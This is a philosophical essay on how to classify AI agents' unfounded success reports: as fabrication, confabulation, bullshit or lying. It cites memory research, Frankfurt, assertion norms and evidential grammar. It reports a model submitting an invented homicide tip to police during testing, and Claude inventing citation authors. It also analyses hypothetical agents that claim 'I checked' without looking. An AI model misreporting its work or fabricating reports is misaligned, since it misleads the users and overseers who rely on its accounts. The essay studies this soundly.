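According to Anthropic's report on the incident, the company was running a test in which the model made up example tasks on random web pages and then performed them. The instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026).

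The agent in Report B did some work, formed a reasonable expectation about the result and overstated its grounds. Deleting "I checked" and adding "probably" would leave an honest and fairly useful report. No similar edit would fix the Philadelphia tip, because "I probably saw someone" is no better than "I saw someone" when there was no sighting and no reason to expect one. Report D is the closest of the four to the tip, but even in D there is a folder to open, and someone else may have put the files there, whereas the tip contained no useful claim apart from the sighting.

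The case also shows how a message can be fabricated without an intention to deceive. According to PhillyVoice, Anthropic says its test records indicate that the model wrote the tip as sample content for a practice task and did not mean to mislead the police. If so, the tip was not a lie under the traditional definition, which requires an intention to deceive. The company has an obvious interest in this explanation, and the evidence for it is the company's own records. But either way, the tip was made up and submitted, and it would have been worthless to a detective.

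The model submitted the text on the real form, where the police expect to hear from witnesses, and did not label it as a sample. This weakens the defence that sample text is no more a report than an actor's lines are, which would be a good one if the model had filled in a practice copy. The police do not simply believe the tips they receive, which their statement described as "a lead to assess", but assessing this one would have meant looking for a witness who did not exist.

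One drawback of using the same word for the tip and for Report B is that skipping a routine check and inventing a witness to a murder are very different acts, even if both involve reporting an observation that nobody made. The research rule partly accounts for this difference, because an institution must also find a significant departure from accepted practice.

### Whether the agent's state of mind still matters

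The main objection to the fabrication view is that it is supposed to apply whatever the agent believed, but seems to require a finding about those beliefs. To fabricate something is to make it up, and people normally do that on purpose, or at least without caring whether it is true. The research rule also requires at least recklessness before anyone is guilty of misconduct.

People do use the word "fabrication" in this way. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for copyright infringement, and the company's lawyers asked Claude to write a citation for a statistics article that an expert witness had relied on. The Decoder's *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team* reports that the citation had the correct link and year but a made-up title and false authors. Anthropic called this an "honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority", because the article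 existed and supported the witness. The Decoder wrote that Claude had "fabricated a source". Anthropic treated fabrication as the opposite of an honest mistake, and as something that a real article could disprove. On the fabrication view, the article's existence shows that the authority was real, but Claude still invented the authors' names.

Defenders of the view can accept that the agent's state of mind matters, but hold that the relevant part is whether it knew it had not looked, rather than what it believed about the files. The technician with the ten bottles may be sincere about the nitrate and still know that five of them are unopened. Neither the research rule nor the Restatement requires doubt about the result. Awareness of the act is enough under the research rule, and under the Restatement it is enough that the speaker knows he lacks the basis he claims.

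This knowledge is often easier to establish than a belief about the outcome. Prosser and Keeton say courts may sometimes infer from the circumstances that a speaker "must have known that he did not know". Records also help establish it. Under the research rule, if a researcher claims to have the records of a disputed experiment but refuses to hand them over, HHS counts the refusal as evidence of misconduct.

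Because fabrication can be reckless, the reply also covers agents that are unsure whether they looked. Suppose the night guard fills in the log for twenty doors at the end of his shift. He can't remember which handles he tried, but he writes "checked" beside every door. He knows that some of the entries may be made up and writes them anyway, though he doesn't know that he missed the back door.

The reply does not apply to an agent that sincerely thinks it looked. A technician might read a gauge on Monday, misremember it as Tuesday's reading and enter it under Tuesday. She neither knows nor suspects that she took no reading that day, so an institution could not find her guilty of misconduct for that entry. A defender of the view could say that the entry is fabricated even though the technician is not a fabricator, since no measurement on Tuesday produced it and anyone using the data should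 discard it. That is a sound reason to discard the number, but "fabricated" sounds like an accusation against the person who entered it, and labelling it "not measured" would give the next user of the data the same information.

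## The views that it is confabulation or bullshit

An agent could write "I checked" because it sincerely but wrongly remembers checking, much as the technician who enters Monday's gauge reading under Tuesday believes what she writes. A psychologist would probably call that confabulation. The agent could also write "I checked" because reports usually contain those words, without caring whether they are true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called that kind of talk bullshit.

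### Stories that the speaker believes

The term "confabulation" comes from medicine. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a research review, the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff first described confabulation in patients with amnesia. In 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished the dream-like stories that some patients tell spontaneously from "confabulation of embarrassment", in which a patient covers a gap in memory. The second kind is now usually called "provoked", because it tends to follow a question.

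Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a patient with memory loss from damage to the front of his brain. He correctly says that he is married and has four children, but he says he married four months ago, although he has been married for 30 years. When his questioner asks how he could have four children after four months, he falsely answers that he adopted them. Henry fills the gap in his memory with something plausible and then defends it with a second invention, without trying to deceive anyone.

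Philosophers apply the term "confabulation" to healthy people too, though they disagree about whether a confabulation has to be false. William Hirstein defines confabulating as making an ill-grounded claim without realising that it is ill-grounded. Bortolotti prefers definitions like this one, because someone with no access to the evidence can still say something true by accident. She adds that people who know their claim is untrue or ill-grounded are engaging in a form of lying or deceit rather than confabulating, so a confabulator is sincere.

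Suppose the night guard did try the back door at two o'clock but has completely forgotten it. At six he imagines trying it, mistakes this for a memory and writes "checked". The entry is true, but only by luck. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* accepts that true confabulations are possible, since the same process can produce accurate and inaccurate memories. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* agrees, but also objects to definitions like Hirstein's, because some genuine memories are ill-grounded too. It looks instead at how the memory came about. The guard's memory fails that test because it came from his imagination and not from his having tried the door.

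Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson ran a famous experiment on everyday confabulation. They asked people to choose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by things like softness or colour rather than position.

Bortolotti imagines two participants who both say they chose a pair of stockings because it was the brightest. Sylvia mistakenly thought it was the brightest and chose it for that reason, so her explanation is accurate even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chose it because of its position and came up with the explanation about brightness afterwards, so only he is confabulating.

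The agent in Report A resembles Sylvia, because it has a false belief about the files and reports it faithfully. In Report B, "I checked" is more like Roberto's explanation. It sounds like the reason the agent is confident, but the actual reason is that move commands usually work.

Report B is a confabulation if the agent sincerely thinks that it listed the folder. Report C is harder to explain this way, because the agent also received an error message. It must have missed or forgotten the message, or it must falsely remember looking into the error and finding the files safe. In Report D, the agent would have to remember a whole job that it never did. Patients like Henry make errors on that scale, but such an error would be surprising in a healthy person who had just sat down to write the report. None of the three is a confabulation if the agent realises that it has no memory of looking.

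### Remembering a check that never happened

People often have to work out whether they did something or only thought about it, a process psychologists call source monitoring. The encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* gives the example of wondering whether one took one's medication. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out an influential account of the process in an article also called *Source Monitoring*.

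On their account, people infer where a memory came from by how much sight, sound, place and feeling it contains, and by whether it fits with what else they know. Lange, Hollins and Bach (2017) explain in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* that this can go wrong because people may not have taken in enough detail at the time, may not consider it when they remember, or may find the details too similar to tell two sources apart. A guard who has tried the same handle on 200 nights can vividly picture trying it whether or not he did so tonight. He also expects to have tried it, which makes the false memory more plausible.

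Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, tested whether imagining an action can produce a memory of doing it. Their two experiments had three stages:

1. Participants heard simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick". They carried out some of them, imagined carrying out others, and only listened to the rest.
2. Ten minutes, a day, a week or two weeks later, they imagined performing various actions one, three or five times. Some of these actions came from the first session and others were new.
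3. In a final test, they said which actions they recognised from the first session, and whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

The more often people imagined an action in the second session, the more likely they were to wrongly claim that they had performed it in the first. This happened even with actions that the first session did not include. Goff and Roediger call the effect imagination inflation.

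Other researchers have found the same effect with stranger actions. In *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination* (Thomas and Loftus, 2002), 210 participants performed or imagined actions that included sitting on dice. False memories again increased with the number of times participants imagined an action. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, participants performed or imagined familiar and bizarre actions on a walk around a campus. Two weeks later, some remembered performing actions they had imagined only once. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* describes such errors as failures of self-knowledge, because people no longer know what they experienced.

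Checking is an action, so these experiments bear directly on Report B. An agent that meant to list the folder, and pictured itself doing so, might later remember having done it. But people have had plenty of time to forget the details two weeks after a campus walk, while an agent may write its report seconds after its last command. The experiments are a better model for a mechanic who signs off a week's inspections on Friday afternoon.

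Lange and colleagues give an idea of how common such errors can be after one day. Pairs of people took turns making letters and other shapes with their bodies until each had performed 45 actions and watched 45. One member of each pair was secretly working for the researchers. The next day, 18 of the real participants tried to repeat their own actions and 17 tried to repeat their partner's. The table gives the average number of actions per participant.

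| What the participant produced | Asked for own actions | Asked for partner's actions |
|---|---|---|
| An action by the right person | 23.8 | 15.9 |
| An action by the other person | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| An action that neither had performed | 6.3 | 8.3 |

More than a fifth of the actions that people produced as their own were ones they had only watched. Some of these were probably guesses that happened to match the partner's actions. In a later experiment, the researchers asked participants to monitor their recall carefully, and people recalling their own actions made about one such error each, compared with 2.6 in an earlier experiment. The comparison is rough because different people took part, but it suggests that some of these errors happen because people don't ask themselves how they know.

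Imagining can also reduce memory errors. *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* studied sentences that imply an event without stating it. For example, someone who reads that a guard turned the key may later remember reading that he locked the door. Forming a mental image while reading made such errors less common, perhaps because picturing the scene gives the reader more detail to remember.

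Making a false report might also change what the person making it remembers. *Can false denials turn fact into fiction?* reports an experiment with 30 people in which participants falsely said they had performed actions they had only imagined, and some later reported really having performed them. The paper acknowledges that imagining the actions may have been enough to cause this. But if the false statement does contribute, a guard who knowingly writes a false "checked" tonight could honestly remember checking when asked about it next month. His testimony would then be a confabulation, though the original entry would still be a lie.

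### Choice blindness

People can also sincerely give a baseless account of an event only moments after it happens. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

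Participants noticed only about a quarter of these switches. When they missed one, they usually explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the photograph in their hand, such as liking the woman's earrings when the face they had chosen had none. The researchers called this choice blindness.

The experiment is good evidence that a fluent explanation can have no basis, but it doesn't show that people invent observations of outcomes. The participants were explaining a preference, and the experimenter had given them misleading evidence about what they had chosen. The agent in Report B had no such evidence that it had listed the folder. Paralysed patients who report having moved a limb are a closer comparison. If anything, choice blindness is a reason to worry about checks that are actually carried out, because the participants looked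 at the result of their choice and still missed that it was wrong.

### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which first appeared in 1986, distinguishes bullshit from lying by the speaker's attitude to the truth. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter ignores it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says that bullshit "need not be false". According to Frankfurt, the bullshitter may not want to deceive people about the facts, but he necessarily tries to deceive them about "his enterprise", or what he is up to.

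One of Frankfurt's examples is quite close to Report B. Fania Pascal, in hospital after having her tonsils out, told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein answered with disgust that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt suggests that Wittgenstein objected to her describing a feeling without caring whether the description was accurate. She did feel terrible, but she had no basis for the comparison.

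The night guard would be bullshitting if he wrote "checked" only because the log has a column for it. He may care whether the door is locked but not whether he tried the handle. Similarly, an agent could be sincere about where the files are and bullshit about how it knows. But if the guard knows as he writes that he never tried the handle, and wants the reader to believe he did, the entry is a lie on the traditional definition, even if he doesn't care about the truth. He is bullshitting without lying only if he hasn't considered whether he tried it or has no view either way.

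### Whether language models bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024, amended a month later in *Correction*) argue in an article about ChatGPT that the false statements of language models are neither lies nor hallucinations but bullshit. A language model writes by repeatedly estimating the likely next word. Its goal, so far as it has one, is to produce text that looks human-written, so they conclude that it writes without regard for whether the text is true.

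In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. *Soft* bullshit requires only that the speaker is indifferent to the truth, while *hard* bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, since a program that has no attitudes cannot care about the truth. They are more cautious about the hard kind because they are not confident that chatbots have intentions.

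This caution leaves Hicks and colleagues open to the objection that soft bullshit is not bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. In the passage Language Log quotes, Frankfurt says that a bullshitter necessarily attempts to deceive people about his enterprise, but a program without intentions can't attempt anything. Hicks and colleagues answer that some of Frankfurt's own examples don't meet this condition either. Pascal was surely not trying to deceive Wittgenstein about her knowledge of injured dogs. Their answer is fair, but it means they are using a broader notion than the one Frankfurt stated.

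Another reply is that developers do train their models to be accurate. PsyPost quotes a 2023 statement by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that factual accuracy is "a significant focus" and that it had used answers users had flagged as incorrect to improve its models. The company has an obvious interest in saying this, and its caring about the truth doesn't mean that the model does. But a model can be sensitive to the truth without caring about it. We don't call a thermometer's readings bullshit, even though it doesn't care about the temperature, because they change when the temperature does.

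The argument is also harder to apply to an AI agent than to a chatbot that only writes text. An AI agent that runs a test, reads the error message and corrects the code is responding to how things are. Even Gemini CLI correctly told Gupta that it couldn't rename a folder while working inside it. Hicks and colleagues replied that models that can consult databases still write their queries and answers by the same word prediction as everything else. An AI agent writes its tool calls that way too, but that doesn't mean the results have no effect on its reports.

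A bigger problem is that their label covers too much. PsyPost quotes them as saying that a model is bullshitting "even when it's right". If so, an AI agent that lists the folder, sees the files and writes "I checked" is bullshitting just as much as the agent in Report B, and the label doesn't help a user decide which of the two to trust. The label would be more useful if it applied only when the agent would have written "I checked" whether or not it had looked. A careful agent's reports would then not count as bullshit, even if word prediction produced them.

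### "Hallucination", "confabulation" or "fabrication"

The most common word for a language model's false statements is "hallucination", but several psychiatrists dislike it. A hallucination is a false perception, and a model that invents a reference has not perceived anything. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation" because the model is making something up. They also think the word avoids suggesting that the model is conscious.

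It may not avoid this completely. Smith and colleagues define confabulation as the production of a false memory without an intention to deceive. A program with no mental states would have no such intention, but it would not have Henry's sincerity either. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also prefer "confabulation", but say that only the behaviour is similar and the mechanisms are fundamentally different. They exclude cases where a model repeats an error from its training data, since it is then misinformed.

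De Boer and colleagues add that language models don't keep track of sources well. But unlike Henry, an AI agent with its full transcript can reread what it did, so a false "I checked" at the end of a short transcript is not much like a gap in memory. The comparison works better in a long task where the agent has only a summary of its earlier steps. If the summary contains a false statement that the files were verified, the agent may repeat it in good faith.

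In *ChatGPT*, the psychiatrist and journal editor Emsley (2023) argues that "hallucination" is too charitable a word. He asked ChatGPT for studies on antipsychotic drugs and the thalamus, a region deep in the brain. It gave him five references. The first was a real study on the wrong subject, and he couldn't trace three of the others. When he told ChatGPT to check an incorrect reference, it apologised and supplied a "correct" one, which was also wrong, as was the next. These replies resemble Report B because ChatGPT presented new references as the results of a check, with no sign that it had checked anything.

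Emsley calls what he received "fabrications and falsifications", citing the US definition of research misconduct. He would accept "confabulations" if one assumes no malicious intent, but fabrication under that definition doesn't require malice.

Other writers use "fabrication" without implying bad faith. *What I make up when I wake up*, a paper on dreams, uses it as a broader term than "confabulation" for what people add when they report a dream. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, use it for any false content that a model actively produces, whatever the model believes. They class an invented reference as "behavioral deception", meaning misleading output that results from training and not from a goal. By their definitions, an AI agent's Report B is both fabricated and deceptive. This makes it easier to sort outputs, because nobody has to decide what the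 agent believed, but most people who hear that an AI agent deceived them will assume it did so intentionally.

According to Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo consider the word "hallucination" imprecise and potentially stigmatising, and want to replace it with the names of specific errors, such as "hasty generalization". That label would suit Report A, where the agent reasons that these files must have moved because files usually do, but it leaves out the invented check that distinguishes Report B.

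"Hallucination" might be the right word in the unusual case where an AI agent received a blank output but processed it as a list of files. Its "I checked" would then be based on something like a false perception. Unlike in Report B, the agent would at least have issued the command to list the folder. De Boer and colleagues similarly find the word more fitting for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke.

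### Telling confabulation from bullshit

A single "I checked" can't be both confabulation and bullshit. An agent that confabulates writes it because it believes it checked, while an agent that bullshits would write it whatever it believed. Bullshitters can happen to believe what they say, but that belief is not why they say it. For example, a politician may like the town he praises in a speech he would have given in any town.

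One way to tell the two apart is to ask the night guard directly whether he tried the handle. If he was bullshitting, the question may make him think about it for the first time, and he may well say no. If he was confabulating, he will probably say yes and perhaps add a detail, as Henry did. Removing the "checked" column from the log would also help, because a bullshitting guard would then stop claiming to have checked, while a confabulating guard would still tell the police that he tried the door.

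These tests are less reliable for an AI agent. If it withdraws "I checked" when the user asks about it, it may have been indifferent to whether the claim was true, or the question may have led it to reread the transcript and correct a sincere mistake. It may also be yielding to the user, since language models sometimes withdraw true statements when challenged. To rule this out, one would have to ask the same question of agents that did list the folder and see how many also withdraw the claim.

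Bullshit seems a more likely explanation than confabulation when an agent has just finished the task and has a full record of it, especially for Reports C and D. Confabulation would require a false memory that persisted despite an error message in C, and a false memory of an entire job in D. Bullshit requires only that the agent wrote the kind of report that usually follows such a task. It also fits the Philadelphia tip, if Anthropic is right that the model was writing sample content. In that case, the model would have written what a witness might say, regardless of whether there was one.

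## What a report of success asserts

Report B differs from Report A only in the words "I checked, and". If those words add a new claim, an agent that knows it never looked can send Report A in good faith but not Report B. If "The files are in the folder" already conveys that the agent looked, the agent misrepresents its evidence in both reports. The claim to have looked could come from the report's wording, from what the wording suggests, or from a rule that some philosophers think applies to every assertion.

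### What the words say

Most philosophers think that people lie only when they explicitly say something they believe to be false. Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* gives the example of a student who wants to slander a professor and tells the dean, "Yesterday, the professor was sober during his lecture." The dean will probably conclude that the professor usually drinks before teaching. But the professor was sober, so the student has misled the dean without lying.

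The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example closer to a report on one's own work. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. An agent would do the same if the user asked, "Did you look in the folder?" and it replied, "The move commands finished without errors."

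A speaker can say something explicitly without using a full sentence. Marsili's examples are a nod in answer to a question, a smoke signal, and the words "For you" from someone pointing at a letter. A tick in a box marked "Door tried" can therefore be a lie. Jennifer Saul proposes that something supplied by the context is part of what someone says only if the words would be neither true nor false without it.

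On Saul's proposal, "Done" can include a claim to have checked, because the word is neither true nor false until we know what the task was. If the user asked the agent to move some files and make sure they arrived, "Done" means that it did both. But "The files are in the folder" is true or false once we know which files and which folder the agent means, so the context can't make a check part of what the agent says, however strongly it suggests one.

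People usually can't lie by leaving something out, but they can if silence is an agreed signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites *People v. Meza* (1987), in which a prospective juror in California didn't speak or raise his hand in response to questions. His silence counted as answering "no", and he was convicted of perjury. A software team could create a similar signal by requiring agents to write "untested" beside every result they haven't checked. An agent that knew the rule and left the word out would be stating that it had checked, and Report A would then mean the same as Report B.

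### What the words suggest

Without such a rule, Report A might still suggest that the agent looked. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature: something a speaker communicates without saying it, which the hearer works out by assuming the speaker is being cooperative. The user might reason that listing a folder takes one command, and that a helpful agent wouldn't state flatly where the files were if it had only guessed.

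A speaker can cancel this kind of implicature by withdrawing the suggestion without contradicting what they said. "The files are in the folder, though I haven't looked" is slightly odd but consistent, whereas "I looked, and the files are in the folder, though I haven't looked" is a contradiction. By this test, the speaker only suggests a check in Report A but states one in Report B.

"All tests pass, though I have not run them" is a harder case, because it sounds contradictory but can be true. Tests are small programs that run parts of a piece of software and compare the results with the expected ones. Many teams have a server that runs them automatically after every change, and an agent that had read the server's results could truthfully say this. Since a test can't pass until it is run, "All tests pass" implies that someone or something ran the tests, but it only suggests that the agent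 did.

"Pass" can also mean, more loosely, that the tests would pass if someone ran them. Similarly, "This key opens the back door" can be true of a key that nobody has tried. An agent that uses the word this way should write "would pass", because most readers will assume the tests have been run.

The agent could have added the words from the cancellation test to Report A, but it didn't. If it expected and wanted the user to infer that it had checked, it misled the user. If it never thought about what the user would infer, it was careless at worst.

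Other philosophers join Meibauer in calling certain suggestions lies. Marsili discusses someone who was bored at a party but says "The party was a blast!", and someone who asks "Did you know that Romualda is pregnant?" while believing she isn't. Neither speaker explicitly states the falsehood, but several philosophers think both are lying. The question about Romualda presupposes, or takes for granted, that she is pregnant. An agent could do the same with "My check of the folder found nothing missing", which presupposes that there was a check.

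Marsili also reports growing experimental evidence that ordinary speakers don't draw the line between lying and misleading where philosophers expected them to. Some take this to support Meibauer's view, on which even Report A could be a lie.

### Whether asserting something means claiming to know it

Timothy Williamson defends the rule Benton starts from, that people should assert only what they know. According to *Assertion and Its Many Norms*, which criticises this rule, Williamson compares it to a rule of a game. Someone who breaks it has still made an assertion, but is open to criticism, even if they had excellent evidence. Keith DeRose and others hold that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it. Williamson thinks this follows from his rule, because anyone who does something that requires authority presents themselves as having that authority.

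On either version, Report A presents the agent as knowing where the files are. Williamson offers three arguments for the rule:

- *Ordinary practice.* People often respond to an assertion with "How do you know?", which assumes that the speaker does know. "You don't know that" is a more aggressive challenge.
- *Lotteries.* It seems wrong to tell someone flatly that their lottery ticket has lost when the only grounds are the odds, even if the odds against it are a million to one. An agent that relies only on the fact that move commands usually work is in a similar position, with much worse odds.
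- *Moore's paradox*, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. "The files are in the folder, but I don't know that they are" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Williamson's rule explains why, since the second half admits that the speaker shouldn't have asserted the first.

Jonathan Kvanvig objects that "Are you certain?" is an equally natural response to an assertion. If the questions people ask showed what assertion requires, then assertion would require certainty as well as knowledge. *Assertion and Its Many Norms* adds that people often accept someone's word while suspecting that the speaker doesn't strictly know. It also questions what is wrong with breaking the rule by accident. Williamson compares knowingly breaking it to cheating, but people aren't cheating when they say something they reasonably and mistakenly think they know.

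The paper argues that the right standard depends on what the speaker is trying to do. Informing someone requires knowledge, while giving an opinion or declaring one's faith does not. In an example from Williamson, a speaker shouts "That is your train" to someone with only moments to catch it. The speaker knows only that it is probably the right train. Williamson thinks the urgency overrides his rule. His critic takes the case as evidence that assertion, like other actions, is subject to practical standards.

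This disagreement matters less for a final report, because the report's purpose is to inform the user. Even critics who think the standard varies could accept that an agent should know what it reports. But an agent can know something without having looked. The night guard can know that the front door is locked because a reliable colleague told him. An agent asked how it knows where the files are could answer, "The command reported that it had moved all twelve," which may be a good answer if the command is reliable.

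At most, then, Williamson's rule adds a claim to *know* to Report A. An agent that realises it is guessing gives a false impression of its evidence, but it probably isn't lying, because it hasn't explicitly said that it knows. (The American legal rule on claiming a basis one lacks is less forgiving, since it covers a basis that the speaker only implies.)

### Languages that mark the source

English speakers can say that something happened without indicating how they know. According to van Elswyk's *Testimony and grammatical evidentials*, about a quarter of the world's languages have evidentials, which are grammatical markers of the speaker's source of evidence. In some of these languages, a statement without one is ungrammatical. In Tariana, a language of the Vaupés area in northwest Amazonia, a speaker who says that José played football has to use a verb form that indicates how they know,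 much as an English speaker has to use one that indicates when it happened.

*Speaking about knowledge* (Aikhenvald, 2023) describes five evidentials in Tariana, which mark how the speaker knows something. They are mainly used for what the speaker saw, perceived by another sense, inferred from visible traces, assumed from reasoning or common sense, or learned from someone else's report. An agent could not write Report A in Tariana, because it would have to either mark the outcome as assumed or use the visual marker and so claim to have seen the files.

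Speakers of Cuzco Quechua, in Peru, have three evidential endings but can leave them out. They use *-si* for what others have told them and *-chá* for conjecture. The third, *-mi*, indicates that the speaker has the best grounds one could expect. For a claim about Pilar eating bread, that means having seen her eat it. For a claim that there are no keys in a backpack, a thorough search is enough. A sentence with no evidential ending normally suggests the same grounds as *-mi*, but listeners will take it as hearsay if everything around it is hearsay. Report A works in much the same way in English, because its unqualified sentence suggests good grounds unless the context suggests otherwise.

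The choice of marker can also affect how far speakers commit themselves to what they say. Van Elswyk notes that a Quechua speaker can say that it is raining, using the hearsay ending, and sensibly add "but I don't believe it", which would be absurd after a plain English "It is raining".

If a speaker uses an eyewitness form for something that did happen but that they didn't see, a listener can't object by saying "That's not true". That reply can deny only the main claim, and the evidential adds a second claim in the background. In van Elswyk's Quechua example, a speaker says that Inés visited her sister and marks it as hearsay. A listener can reply "That's not true, she only visited her mother", but not "That's not true, you were not told this". To challenge a false eyewitness form, the listener would have to say something like "You didn't see it".

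Aikhenvald would call such a statement a lie if the speaker uses the wrong marker to mislead people. She also stresses that evidentials have no direct connection with truth, so she doesn't seem to require what the speaker says about the event to be false. A philosopher who thinks lies must be explicit might hesitate to call it a lie, because the false claim is in the background, as in the question about Romualda.

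A listener would need to know the language well before accusing anyone. Aikhenvald describes a Tariana man who looked at his bank account and told her in a voice message that a payment had arrived. He used the marker for inference, although he had seen the statement himself, because she had not seen it.

Some speakers of these languages seem to use "lie" even more broadly. Van Elswyk quotes an earlier remark by Aikhenvald that Indigenous people in the Vaupés area complain that outsiders speaking Portuguese aren't explicit enough and often "lie". By that standard, even Report A would be suspect. But the complaint is about vagueness in Portuguese, so it is weak evidence about what counts as a lie in English.

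Turkish verbs can take a direct or an indirect evidential form, depending on how the speaker learned of the event. In *Eyes do not lie but words do*, Arslan, Tunalı and colleagues (2024) asked 40 native speakers to read sentences whose form either matched or didn't match the source of the information, and to judge whether each was deceptive. Participants tended to judge the mismatched sentences untruthful, and they looked longer at the verb. This suggests that readers treat a false indication of source as a kind of dishonesty. However, they also judged sentences with the indirect form to be lies more often than those with the direct form, so they may have been partly suspicious of secondhand information in general. A mismatch could also have made them doubt the event itself, in which case their answers don't show how they would judge a speaker who was right about what happened.

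### How Report B can be a lie

In English, "I checked" is a direct assertion. A user who reads Report B can reply, "That's not true, you never looked," while agreeing that the files are in the folder. So the case for calling the report a lie doesn't depend on how philosophers classify implicatures, presuppositions or evidentials. If the agent knows it didn't look and wants the user to believe it did, "I checked" is a lie on the traditional definition, even if the agent is right about the files.

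One possible defence of Report B is that "checked" is vague, and an agent might honestly count the absence of an error message as a check. The report would then give the user a poor idea of what the agent did, but it wouldn't be a lie. This defence would not work if the agent had written the much more specific "I listed the folder". It would also be hard to use for Report D, where the agent issued no commands and so received no output that it could have mistaken for a check.

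"I checked" can reassure the user only if the user believes it. This is true even if the agent's aim is only to convince the user that the files are in the folder, which the agent thinks is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where a speaker doesn't want the hearer to believe the literal words. A servant tells an unwelcome visitor, "Madam is not at home," expecting him to understand that it isn't a convenient time to see her. The guard's "checked" would be similar if everyone who read the log knew that guards wrote it beside every door as a formality. Most users of an agent don't take its "I checked" as a formality.

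Marsili notes that a popular view among philosophers who don't think lying requires an intention to deceive is that the speaker must instead take responsibility for the statement's truth. An agent that writes "I checked" in a final report takes that responsibility even if it doesn't care whether the user believes it.

### Six common phrases

The table sorts some typical phrases by what they commit an agent to when it uses them in a final report without further explanation. "Production" is the version of a piece of software that its users depend on.

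| Phrase | What it commits the agent to about the result | What it commits the agent to about a check | What it only suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Done" | The agent has completed the task | Nothing, unless the task included a check | The agent looked at the result |
| "Should work" | The agent expects it to work | Nothing | The agent hasn't tried it |
| "Tests pass" | The current code passes its tests | Someone or something ran them | The agent ran them |
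| "I ran the tests" | Nothing | The agent ran them | They passed |
| "Verified" | The claim is true | The agent checked it in some way | The method was a good one |
| "Confirmed in production" | It works in the live version | The agent has evidence from the live version | The evidence is from after the latest change |

"Should work" is the safest phrase for an agent that hasn't tested the software. Marsili doesn't count guesses or bets as lies about the thing guessed, so an agent that says this isn't lying if the software then crashes. It would still be misrepresenting its own expectations if it thought a crash was likely.

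"I ran the tests" is more specific than "Tests pass" about what the agent did, but it doesn't give the result. It would be true even if half the tests had failed. In a report of success, it would then be misleading in the same way as the student's remark about the sober professor.

An agent that writes "Verified" asserts both that it checked and that the result is true, because nobody can verify that files are in a folder when they aren't. If the agent lists the wrong folder, sees files with the right names and writes "Verified", its statement is false but may be an honest mistake. An agent that writes "Verified" without having checked anything is in the same position as the agent in Report B.

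An agent that reports "confirmed in production" also claims that it checked the live version of the software. If it tried only a test copy, it did a real check, but not the one it reported. If it knows this, it is lying about the check, even if the live version works.

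## Whether an agent can know what it did without looking

If a flat report presents the agent as knowing where the files are, the agent that wrote Report A needs some way of knowing this without listing the folder. People seem to have such knowledge all the time. Someone who has just posted a letter can say so without checking the postbox, and a good typist can say what she is typing without watching her fingers.

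### Writing with one's eyes shut

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. She introduced the idea by pointing out that people know some of their own movements this way. For example, someone with their eyes shut can usually say that they have just raised an arm.

The claim is more surprising when the action reaches beyond the body. Özaltun (2016) explains in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* that Anscombe also applied it to opening a window and painting a wall yellow, although people normally find out whether a window is open by looking. Anscombe held that opening a window just is making certain movements with the result that the window opens. She therefore rejected the reply that a person knows without looking only what they are doing, and has to look to find out what is happening.

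In her best-known example, Anscombe writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She thinks she can say that this is what she is writing without adding "if my intention is getting executed". One objection is that she would have said the same thing even if the chalk had left no mark. She answers with a remark from the ancient Greek philosopher Theophrastus that in such a case "the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment". Similarly, someone who says "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B says something false, but she should correct the pressing rather than the statement.

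The agent behind Report A could use this defence to say that it went wrong in moving the files, not in judging where they were. But this only explains what kind of mistake it made. Özaltun argues that if the chalk leaves no mark, Anscombe doesn't know that she is writing, because nobody can know something that isn't true. Some other readers take Anscombe to mean that her knowledge would be the same either way, but it is hard to see how she could know that there are words on a blank board. On Özaltun's reading, the agent knows where the files are only in the lucky variant, if at all.

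Philosophers also disagree about whether this kind of knowledge extends to finished results. Michael Thompson thinks people have it only while an action is under way. On his view, an agent could know "I am moving the files" this way, but not "The files are in the folder". Özaltun thinks it extends to the result, citing Anscombe's example of a man who directs the construction of a house only by giving orders. He can't see the house and receives no reports, but he can say what it is like.

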